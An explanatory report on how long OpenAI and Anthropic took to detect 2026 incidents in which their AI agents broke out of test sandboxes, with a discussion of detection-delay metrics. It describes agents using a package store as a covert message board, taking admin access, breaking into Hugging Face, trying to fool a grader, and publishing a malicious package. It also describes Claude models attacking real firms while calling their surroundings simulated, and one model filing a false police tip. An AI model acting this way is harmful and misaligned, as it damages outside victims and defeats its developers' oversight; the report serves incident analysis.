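# How quickly AI developers detect harmful actions by their own agents, and why their fixes fail

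## What is an internal agent incident, and how is detection delay measured?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and using software tools. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many agents inside their own systems, often with models that the public never sees. An internal agent incident is a harmful or forbidden action by one of these agents, either in the developer's own systems or in an environment that someone runs for the developer. Both companies published accounts of such incidents in 2026. The effects can reach outsiders, as in OpenAI's case, where agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

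Detection delay is the time from the first harmful action until people who can act understand what is happening. It matters because agents work fast. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

### How developers run agents

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. One agent's attempt at one task is a run. Tests, which developers also call evaluations, work similarly, but the scores are used to measure the model, not to change it. Employees also use agents as coding assistants on the company's real code.

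Training and test runs normally take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems and the internet. The isolation is seldom complete, because many tasks need outside resources. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes the setup the company used until July 2026. Each run had its own container, a walled-off software environment with a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. Separate controls governed what the container could reach over the network. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing. Packages came from a store that OpenAI hosted so that containers would not have to contact public sites. Agents in otherwise separate runs used this shared store to leave each other notes.

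Every run produces a transcript, which records the model's reasoning, its actions and the results. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes before it acts. People or other AI models can read it for signs of cheating or intrusion, but there is far too much for people to read unaided. OpenAI's review after the break-in, for example, covered millions of runs. Evidence of a harmful action may therefore be stored for months before anyone looks at it.

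Products for the public have safeguards that many of these internal runs lack. OpenAI's include classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and standing instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds. Its coding product also has a mode in which a second model reviews risky commands before they take effect. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, without its production classifiers, because blocking a task would prevent testers from measuring what the model could do without them. OpenAI wanted to estimate the model's maximum ability and design safeguards to match.

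Containment therefore depends mostly on the sandbox. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. The exact factor is unreliable because OpenAI designed the measurement after the break-in and some of the related experiments were preliminary. Still, a model is probably much more likely to break out in a hacking test than in a product.

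### What counts as an incident

The definition of an incident that security teams already use also covers actions by AI agents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security policies or rules of acceptable use. The guidance's examples all involve an attacker, but the definition does not require one. An agent that logs in to a server its instructions put off limits has caused an incident, even if it does no damage.

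Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training or testing without doing the task as intended, makes it harder to decide what counts as an incident. An agent that copies an answer from a public website has cheated, but OpenAI points out that finding shortcuts can also be desirable, so the two are hard to separate in training. One of OpenAI's agents, asked to recreate a software library, exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the hidden original and copied it. That agent also crossed a security boundary, so a count of incidents should include it. Two companies that define incidents differently will report different numbers of incidents and different start dates for the same behaviour.

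### From onset to recurrence

An invented case shows the stages. At 09:00 on June 1, an agent in a test run logs in to a server outside its sandbox with a password it found. This is the onset, the time of the first harmful or forbidden action. At 15:00 a monitoring tool raises an alert about the login. This is the first signal, the first alert or human observation that could have revealed the incident. The engineer on duty assumes the login belongs to a planned test and closes the alert.

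At 09:00 on June 10 a colleague who is clearing a full disk finds the agent's files and works out where they came from. This is recognition, the point when someone able to act first understands that an incident is under way. By 13:00 the team has stopped the agents and cut off their access, which is called containment. Eradication, the removal of everything the agents left behind, such as accounts, keys and messages, takes until 09:00 on June 14. Notification follows on June 20, when the company tells the server's owner. On July 2 another agent gets in by the same route, which counts as a recurrence because the same kind of harmful action has happened after a fix.

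First signal and recognition need separate names because, as Nelson and colleagues note, it often takes further analysis to decide whether a suspicious event is an incident. Containment and eradication also need separate names, more so for agents than for human intruders. An agent's run ends by itself, but a key or message it leaves in a shared service remains there, and agents in later runs can pick it up.

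The usual security metrics are the times between these points, averaged over many incidents. Mean time to detect runs from the start of a problem to its detection. Mean time to respond usually runs from detection to some stage of the response, but the R in its abbreviation, MTTR, may stand for respond, repair, resolve or recover, depending on the organisation, according to ScienceLogic, a vendor of monitoring software. *Incident Metrics*, a page in the software company GitLab's handbook, sets a target of under 30 minutes for MTTR "to mitigation", which can come well before a full repair. Dwell time, the security industry's term for how long an intruder is present before anyone detects it, corresponds most closely to the time from onset to recognition.

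The invented incident gives all of the following figures:

| Interval | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first signal | Onset to first signal | 6 hours |
| Detection delay | Onset to recognition | 9 days |
| Time to understand the signal | First signal to recognition | 8 days 18 hours |
| Response time, counted from recognition | Recognition to containment | 4 hours |
| Response time, counted from the alert | First signal to containment | 8 days 22 hours |
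| Time the agents had access | Onset to containment | 9 days 4 hours |
| Time to full clean-up | Onset to eradication | 13 days |

The agents had access for more than nine days, and almost all of that time passed between the alert and the moment someone understood it. The company could still truthfully announce that its tools detected the intrusion in six hours and that its staff contained it within four hours of recognising it. A reader would add the two figures and conclude that the intrusion lasted ten hours.

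In real incidents, too, the measured delay depends on which event counts as the start. An alert on July 19 started OpenAI's response. That was eight days after its agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers, on July 11, and 68 days after their first note in the package store, on May 12. The company can also choose the period that an investigation covers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), an outside inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, covered July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope.

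Some published accounts are too ambiguous to calculate even one interval with confidence. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) quotes a software fault notice stating that staff "noted" unexpected behaviour between 23:00 one evening and 15:45 the next day. The blog's author could not tell whether the fault lasted for those hours or staff only noticed it then, and left such cases out of the analysis.

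### What an average hides

Suppose a developer has found five incidents, with detection delays of 1 hour, 4 hours, 2 days, 9 days and 200 days. The median, or middle value, is 2 days. The mean, the total divided by five, is about 42 days, though no incident took close to that long to detect. The 200-day case contributes 40 of those 42 days. The median would still be 2 days if that case had lasted 20 days or 2,000.

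The mean and the median both leave out incidents that nobody ever finds. If the developer had never discovered the 200-day case, its mean would be 2.8 days and its median about 1 day, so its detection would look much faster even though it had missed its worst incident. The incidents most likely to be missing are also the ones with the longest delays, so averages over known incidents tend to understate how long detection takes.

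Investigators may also be unable to tell when an incident began if the earliest logs have been deleted. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly review by the security firm Mandiant, describes intrusions using one stealthy program that went unnoticed for 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. If an investigator dates the onset to the oldest surviving log entry, the measured delay will be too short.

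A search of old records pushes the average the other way. Suppose the same developer runs a new monitor over a year of stored transcripts and finds three more incidents, which began 150, 250 and 300 days earlier. The mean over all eight cases rises from 42 days to about 114, and the median from 2 days to nearly 80. The developer now knows about more of its incidents and detection has not slowed, but its figures look much worse because the search added several long delays at once.

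Even the median can mislead after a search of old records, because the search changes which incidents are in the sample. Mandiant's median rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025, and the firm attributes the rise largely to an increase in long-hidden espionage and fraudulent-worker cases. One remedy is to group incidents by the month they began and separately list those found by searching old records. A developer that publishes only a yearly average has a small incentive not to search for old incidents.

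### The case against mean-time metrics

Engineers who study software failures object more broadly to these averages. According to Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair No Longer Serves as a Useful Security Metric*, MTTR began in manufacturing as the average time to repair a failed physical part. Software incidents lack the fairly regular pattern with which such parts wear out. The best-known evidence comes from the VOID (Verica Open Incident Database), a collection of public incident reports. In the talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022), who started the database, drew on almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations. Most incidents were short and a few were very long, so the mean was typical of neither group.

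Nash also considers the raw durations unreliable because people judge the start and end of an incident differently. One company's MTTR for a quarter looked alarming because of a 116-hour incident that turned out to be an update to some logs. Across about 7,000 incidents with a severity rating, Nash found essentially no correlation between duration and severity.

A more serious problem is that MTTR can fail to show a real improvement. Davidovič, a Google engineer, tested this in *Incident Metrics in SRE*. According to Nash, Davidovič split the durations of past incidents into two halves, shortened the incidents in one half, and compared the means over many simulated repetitions. Nash repeated the exercise with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. MTTR appeared to get longer in about a third of the simulations, even though incidents had been shortened in every one.

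The five invented delays illustrate this. Suppose the developer becomes twice as fast at detecting everything, but the following year there are, by chance, two incidents of the 200-day kind and none of the 9-day kind. The delays are now 30 minutes, 2 hours, 1 day, 100 days and 100 days, and their mean is about 40 days, only two days less than before.

People still use MTTR despite these arguments. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast from a conference of reliability engineers, Alexander complained that the metric had returned in a keynote, and the host acknowledged that people still make decisions with it.

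The criticism applies only partly to agent incidents. It mostly concerns how long outages last, and customers tend to notice outages quickly. A quiet break-in can go on until someone looks, and every extra day gives the agents more time to act, so the delay in a single case is worth knowing even though it does not measure the harm. The objection to averages is stronger for agent incidents, because the public record of them is very small, while the VOID has thousands of incidents. USENIX, an association of computing professionals, also cautioned when the VOID was launched that public incident reports are not necessarily unbiased or complete. AI developers likewise choose much of what they publish.

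Some alternatives are less affected by skewed data. GitLab also tracks the share of serious incidents that its staff mitigate within 30 minutes, with a target above 80%, and the share that the company detects internally. One very long delay does not distort a share, though it still omits incidents that nobody finds. Nash also recommends counting near misses, but acknowledges that people will disagree about what qualifies. For example, on May 8, 2026, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store. Seven weeks later, other agents took administrator control of the same store.

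## How long did OpenAI take to notice its agents' break-ins in 2026?

The alert that started OpenAI's main response came at 12:03 on July 19, 2026. Its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers almost eight days earlier, and had taken administrator control of OpenAI's own package store more than three weeks earlier. Some staff had seen parts of this activity as early as late May. Hugging Face independently found the intrusion, shut the agents out and announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

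Most of the times below come from the table of events in OpenAI's technical report, and all are in UTC.

### The package store, April 20 to July 7

An agent first stored a file of its own in the package store, as far as is known, at 07:59 on April 20. OpenAI does not explain what the file was for, and it may have done no harm. The first clear attempt to get around a restriction was the failed bid for internet access on May 8.

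At 17:06 on May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the store, so none of this required a break-in. On May 13, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, one agent also searched for the missing file there, using a leaked access token that belonged to a Hugging Face user.

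At 18:24 on May 26, agents reached the internet through the package store. Over the next three hours, agents with access to a separate web gateway used leaked tokens to write to Hugging Face and set up two relays there to forward their requests to other sites. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

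On June 11, about two weeks after that sighting, OpenAI began training the model behind most of the later attack. The date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), software developer Simon Willison's chronology based on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. The new model could access the store and the messages earlier agents had left. By June 17, agents were also exchanging messages on a second copy of the store.

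At 20:15 on June 26, agents exploited a flaw in the store and gained administrator access. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give the hour of the alert, but it must have come between about 4 and 28 hours after the takeover, so the tool itself was fairly quick.

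The agents kept their access for another week, and by June 29 they were running their own programs on the store. Late on July 4 their traffic overloaded the store and crashed it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and staff who were restoring the store noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50. They found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI discovered the June takeover because the store had crashed, so agents that sent less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

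Later that day OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store went live at 01:16 on July 6, with the known route to administrator access closed. The company reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the store's software, and let hacking tests resume on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board, even though responders had found it on June 27.

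### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 8 to 13

The rebuilt store kept agents off the internet for less than two days. At 00:06 on July 8, they reached a public website through it. According to Greenblatt, the earliest new test run in the data from METR and Redwood Research had started about three hours before. At 16:01, agents began leaving messages in the store again, using a different method.

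On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for other agents. At 04:38 on July 11, a dataset that an agent had doctored caused a Hugging Face server to return confidential settings, including credentials. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

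Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators classed as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Greenblatt and the other investigators do not know why. They suspect that an external process ended the runs, because so many stopped together and none had mentioned a shared deadline. If that is right, something in OpenAI's systems probably weakened the attack a week before the alert, apparently without anyone there realising an attack was under way.

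The remaining agents carried on and copied Hugging Face source code in the first hour of July 13. At 08:46, agents used another flaw to regain administrator control of OpenAI's package store. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems the same day.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in its tests, each meant to work alone. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

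Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that prove a task is complete. But they believed an automatic grader would check their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI did not use such a grader, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

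The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. When an agent showed on July 11 that Hugging Face's server would disclose files, hundreds of others stopped their other work. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

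Activity on this scale left a great deal of evidence. On July 20, OpenAI copied the part of the store that held the main board. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which around 1.2 million made up the messages. The investigators estimated from a sample that over 90% of the rest came from agents cheating on hacking tasks and less than 5% from ordinary use. Anyone who had looked through that part of the store during the attack would probably have seen that something was badly wrong.

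The counts are estimates. The investigators had more transcripts than people could read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. To check how complete their data was, the investigators looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that they had data on the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. It is therefore safe to say that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but the figure of 700 is less certain because some may have joined only briefly.

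### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face announced the attack on Thursday, July 16. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but it did not give the hour. It had already cut off the agents that Monday.

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security records. Several warnings taken together pointed to the break-in. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done, which took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, which the company could run on its own computers.

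Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a more detailed account on July 27. It was also less flattering, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze. During the attack, several security tools produced warnings, but the system did not raise their severity as it should have, and nobody put them together. Most of the attack took place on Saturday and Sunday, so thin weekend staffing may have contributed to the delay. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

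The attack was also hard to reconstruct because the agents sent data out through public websites and in coded form. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the code.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, and 44% of them fell on July 11. The last action came after staff had cut network access, so Hugging Face must have recognised the attack within about 46 hours of the first command on its servers. In that time, the agents gained administrator-level access and copied private code.

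### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which model had carried it out. It considered that someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an openly available model with no restrictions, but not that a developer might have been running its own test without the usual safeguards.

OpenAI did not suspect its own agents either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The agents' transcripts and the message board were in OpenAI's systems at the time.

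The July 19 alert concerned unusual requests from accounts connected to the package store and did not mention Hugging Face. Investigators later linked the requests to ExploitGym runs. That day, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's infrastructure, some with keys left over from earlier activity. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI treats the agents' activity that day as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so it discovered its part in that break-in while investigating a different intrusion.

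During their investigation, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account on an outside file-hosting service where the agents had stored data. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. According to Willison, this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

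Matching credentials were not conclusive, since agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public pages where other attackers could also have found them. Hugging Face had stronger evidence, because its investigation had found both the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. OpenAI does not report when Hugging Face first noticed either clue, or whether the name came up when the companies spoke on July 17. If it had, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

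Greenblatt quotes transcripts in which agents noticed that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working around the time Hugging Face shut them out. One agent reported this on the message board.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported it that day. OpenAI's tools had picked up later activity in OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. But after describing how the models had reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems, but did not date either discovery. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that OpenAI had spotted the Hugging Face attack by itself.

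### How long each stage went unnoticed

The intervals below follow from the times in OpenAI's table. "Decisive alert" means the alert of July 19.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file in the package store to decisive alert | April 20, 07:59 | July 19, 12:03 | About 90 days |
| First message to decisive alert | May 12, 17:06 | July 19, 12:03 | About 68 days |
| First internet access through the store to decisive alert | May 26, 18:24 | July 19, 12:03 | About 54 days |
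| Administrator access to opened incident | June 26, 20:15 | July 5, 19:50 | Just under 9 days |
| Renewed internet access to decisive alert | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 12:03 | About 11.5 days |
| First code run at Hugging Face to decisive alert | July 11, 16:07 | July 19, 12:03 | About 7.8 days |
| Second administrator access to decisive alert | July 13, 08:46 | July 19, 12:03 | About 6.1 days |

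Of these figures, 7.8 days is the closest to a detection delay for the Hugging Face break-in, but it is slightly too short because it ends with an alert about something else. OpenAI recognised the connection at some point on July 20, between 8.3 and 9.3 days after the first command. Hugging Face took less than two days. OpenAI arguably had the easier job, because it had transcripts in which the agents wrote out their plans, while Hugging Face had to work from traces on its servers.

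The 68-day figure needs care because it starts with a request for a missing file, which was not a break-in, and covers several separate groups of agents. May 26 is a better starting point for the misuse of the store, because agents used it that evening to reach the internet without permission. From then, OpenAI took 40 days to open a security incident and 54 days to reach the decisive alert.

The internal team's sighting came at about the same time as the first internet access, and the June 27 alert came within roughly a day of the administrator takeover. None of these intervals therefore measures how long OpenAI went without any warning. About eight weeks passed between that first sighting and the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. For most of that time, some people at the company had seen part of what was happening, so most of the delay was in understanding the signals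 and acting on them.

### What remains uncertain

The estimated start date of the activity may change again. In Willison's chronology, from the talk in early August, an agent discovered on May 8 that it could write files to the store. OpenAI's later technical report dates the first such file to April 20, but describes it only as the earliest confirmed for 2026 on that copy of the store. The date when agents gained free access to the internet is also somewhat uncertain. The table's entry for May 26 describes the store as a relay to arbitrary outside hosts, but the entry for June 4 lists the first request to an arbitrary destination.

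The two companies' timelines also disagree in places. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. According to noze's summary, they were running commands there with full control from 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI dates the first commands to 08:30 and the first confirmed full control to 11:34. This discrepancy does not affect the intervals in the table, but it shows that a start time can be off by several hours even after a detailed investigation.

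OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts that Greenblatt and the other investigators read date from July 7 or later. They saw one transcript from before the rebuild and no board messages from June 26 to July 6. OpenAI told them that the switch to a new store had erased the old messages. In its own report, OpenAI says that staff preserved the old store's storage, but not whether the messages survived there. The investigators had no mandate to confirm OpenAI's account, so the chronology before July 7 rests almost entirely on the company's own work and on CrowdStrike, a security firm it brought in to validate key findings.

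The days just before the alert are even less well documented. OpenAI's table has no entries between 09:16 on July 13 and 12:03 on July 19, and Hugging Face's record ends on July 13. The copied message board has entries dated up to July 19. Agents had regained administrator access to the store on July 13, so it would be useful to know what they did with it over those six days.

OpenAI reported on July 28 that its models had also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as that incident. OpenAI did not give dates for the cases from other tests, so the table omits their detection delays.

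## How long did Anthropic's incidents go unnoticed?

Anthropic took six to eight months to discover the earliest known case in which Claude, its family of AI models, broke into a real organisation's systems. The break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Three similar cases occurred from April onwards, and Anthropic identified all three on July 24, one day after it started looking. It looked because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and no alarm led to any of the discoveries.

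### Four break-ins during hacking tests

All four cases happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that designs and helps run hacking tests. In each test, an agent had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Neither company knew about the connection. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

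Anthropic described three of the cases on July 30. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the most serious harm reported then came from Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the test shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It continued in every run even though it recognised that the target was real. In a longer assessment on September 9, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

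Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. The checks evidently worked much faster than anyone at Anthropic, but removing the package did not show that it came from an AI developer's test. Anthropic told PyPI about the connection after conducting its own search.

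An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's web application. It stopped after identifying the system as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this case last and has therefore studied it less than the other three. Its preliminary view is that the case was no more severe than the others.

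| Model | Onset | Recognition | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 6 to 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | July 24, 2026 | At most 114 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | July 24, 2026 | At most 114 days |
| Internal research model | April 2026 or later | July 24, 2026 | At most 114 days |

The exact delays can't be calculated because Anthropic said in its July announcement only that the earliest incidents "date to April". A break-in on April 1 would have gone unnoticed for 114 days, and one on April 30 for 85 days. Any later break-ins went unnoticed for less time.

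Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who checked once a day could have caught the longest ones in progress.

The victims did not raise the alarm either. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations described in its first announcement, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the same announcement, Anthropic made the broader claim that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", although it was still trying to reach the third. Hugging Face recognised the intrusion into its systems in under two days, so it may be an unusually alert victim.

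### A search prompted by OpenAI

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It looked for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The same day, it found transcripts suggesting this had happened, and it stopped all its hacking tests. It identified the three break-ins on Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday, July 27.

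Six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, contained the attacks. Anthropic found them within two days, using transcripts it already had. It could have found the April cases months earlier by running the same search then.

Anthropic described the review as "proactive" and gave this as one of the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. The review was proactive in the sense that no victim had complained, but Anthropic acknowledged that it began the review after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, repeats this acknowledgment. Without OpenAI's alert of July 19, Anthropic's three cases would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

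Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss events this rare. If Anthropic had drawn a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, for example, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 6%. With a 10% sample, it would have been slightly less than half.

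Anthropic acted quickly once it knew something was wrong. It also did so in a case caused by people rather than an agent, in which contractors misused their access to Anthropic's models. The access stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning of it.

Anthropic took longer to work out why the models had attacked than to find the attacks. On July 30 it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted these statements as what Claude believed. On September 9, 47 days after identifying the three cases, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It now thought the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified continuing.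 It wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

That was probably the right order, because the victims needed to know about the stolen credentials straight away and an explanation of the models' reasoning could wait. But it means the first public account of an incident can be wrong about the cause even when it gives the date and the damage correctly.

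### The missed transcripts and the larger search

The July review had also missed a break-in. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to publish soon. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling material for a review by METR. When it scanned the missing set, it found the January break-in.

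The mistake seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to examine, not in judging what they contained. Such mistakes are hard to notice from the results, because a search that leaves out a group of runs produces the same clean report as one that covers the group and finds nothing. Anthropic discovered the gap only because an outside review required it to gather the records again.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which probes the dangerous abilities of new models. They also included many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The search had two stages:

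1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for harmful behaviour.

The search found the same four break-ins again and nothing else of "similar or worse severity".

Finding the four known cases again shows that the method works on break-ins of this kind. It also gives a rough idea of how many the search could have missed. Suppose the search has the same chance of catching each break-in, independently of the others. If that chance is 90%, it catches all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the chance is 70%, it still catches all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). So finding all four is quite compatible with a search that misses three in every ten break-ins.

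The absence of new cases is more informative, because it makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records contain many more break-ins like these four, although there could easily be one or two. If there were ten more, even a search with only a 50% chance of catching each one would miss all ten less than once in a thousand attempts, but it would miss a single one half the time.

This calculation assumes that any undiscovered cases resemble the known ones, which may be false. Anthropic knew about all four when it designed the larger search, so it could have chosen to look for signs that fit them. An agent that attacked only Anthropic's internal systems might never have produced a public address, so the initial scan could have missed it. The takeover of OpenAI's package store was partly an attack on internal systems. The second stage also depended on Claude's judgement, and one of Anthropic's newer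 monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation when the company tried it on that transcript.

Less serious problems were more common. On August 31, Anthropic reported that automated checks of recent internal tests of unreleased models had found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of. None had led to a break-in outside the sandbox, and Anthropic was still fixing them.

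METR may find more incidents. By September 9 it had signed an agreement with Anthropic for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents occurred, which it lacked in its OpenAI inquiry. That access matters because the January case was older than anything in Anthropic's first announcement.

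### The cases disclosed in October

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a further group of incidents, in which Claude had acted on real websites and servers during tests and internal use. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), they fell into four categories. Claude had:

- run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
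- submitted sensitive forms on real websites;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that these cases were much less severe than the four break-ins and had minimal effect.

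The best-documented case is a false tip about an unsolved murder. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

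Anthropic told the police it discovered the tip on September 28, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). That is a detection delay of 72 days. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, nine days after the discovery and 81 days after the tip, a delay the department called unacceptable. In July it had notified the victims of the break-ins within three days of identifying them, though stolen credentials are more urgent than a tip that nobody had acted on.

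The police did not notice the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The spam filter prevented any harm by keeping the tip from homicide investigators, but it also reduced the chance that a detective would follow up the tip, find that it was false and ask where it came from.

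Neither of Anthropic's earlier searches led it to disclose the tip. The July review began five days after the tip but covered only hacking tests. The search of 481 million transcripts included many other kinds of test, and Anthropic announced its results on September 9, 19 days before it discovered the tip, according to the date it gave the police. That search either did not include the run or did not identify the tip as a serious incident. Either way, the assurance that there were "no other cases of similar or worse severity" was narrower than it might have seemed.

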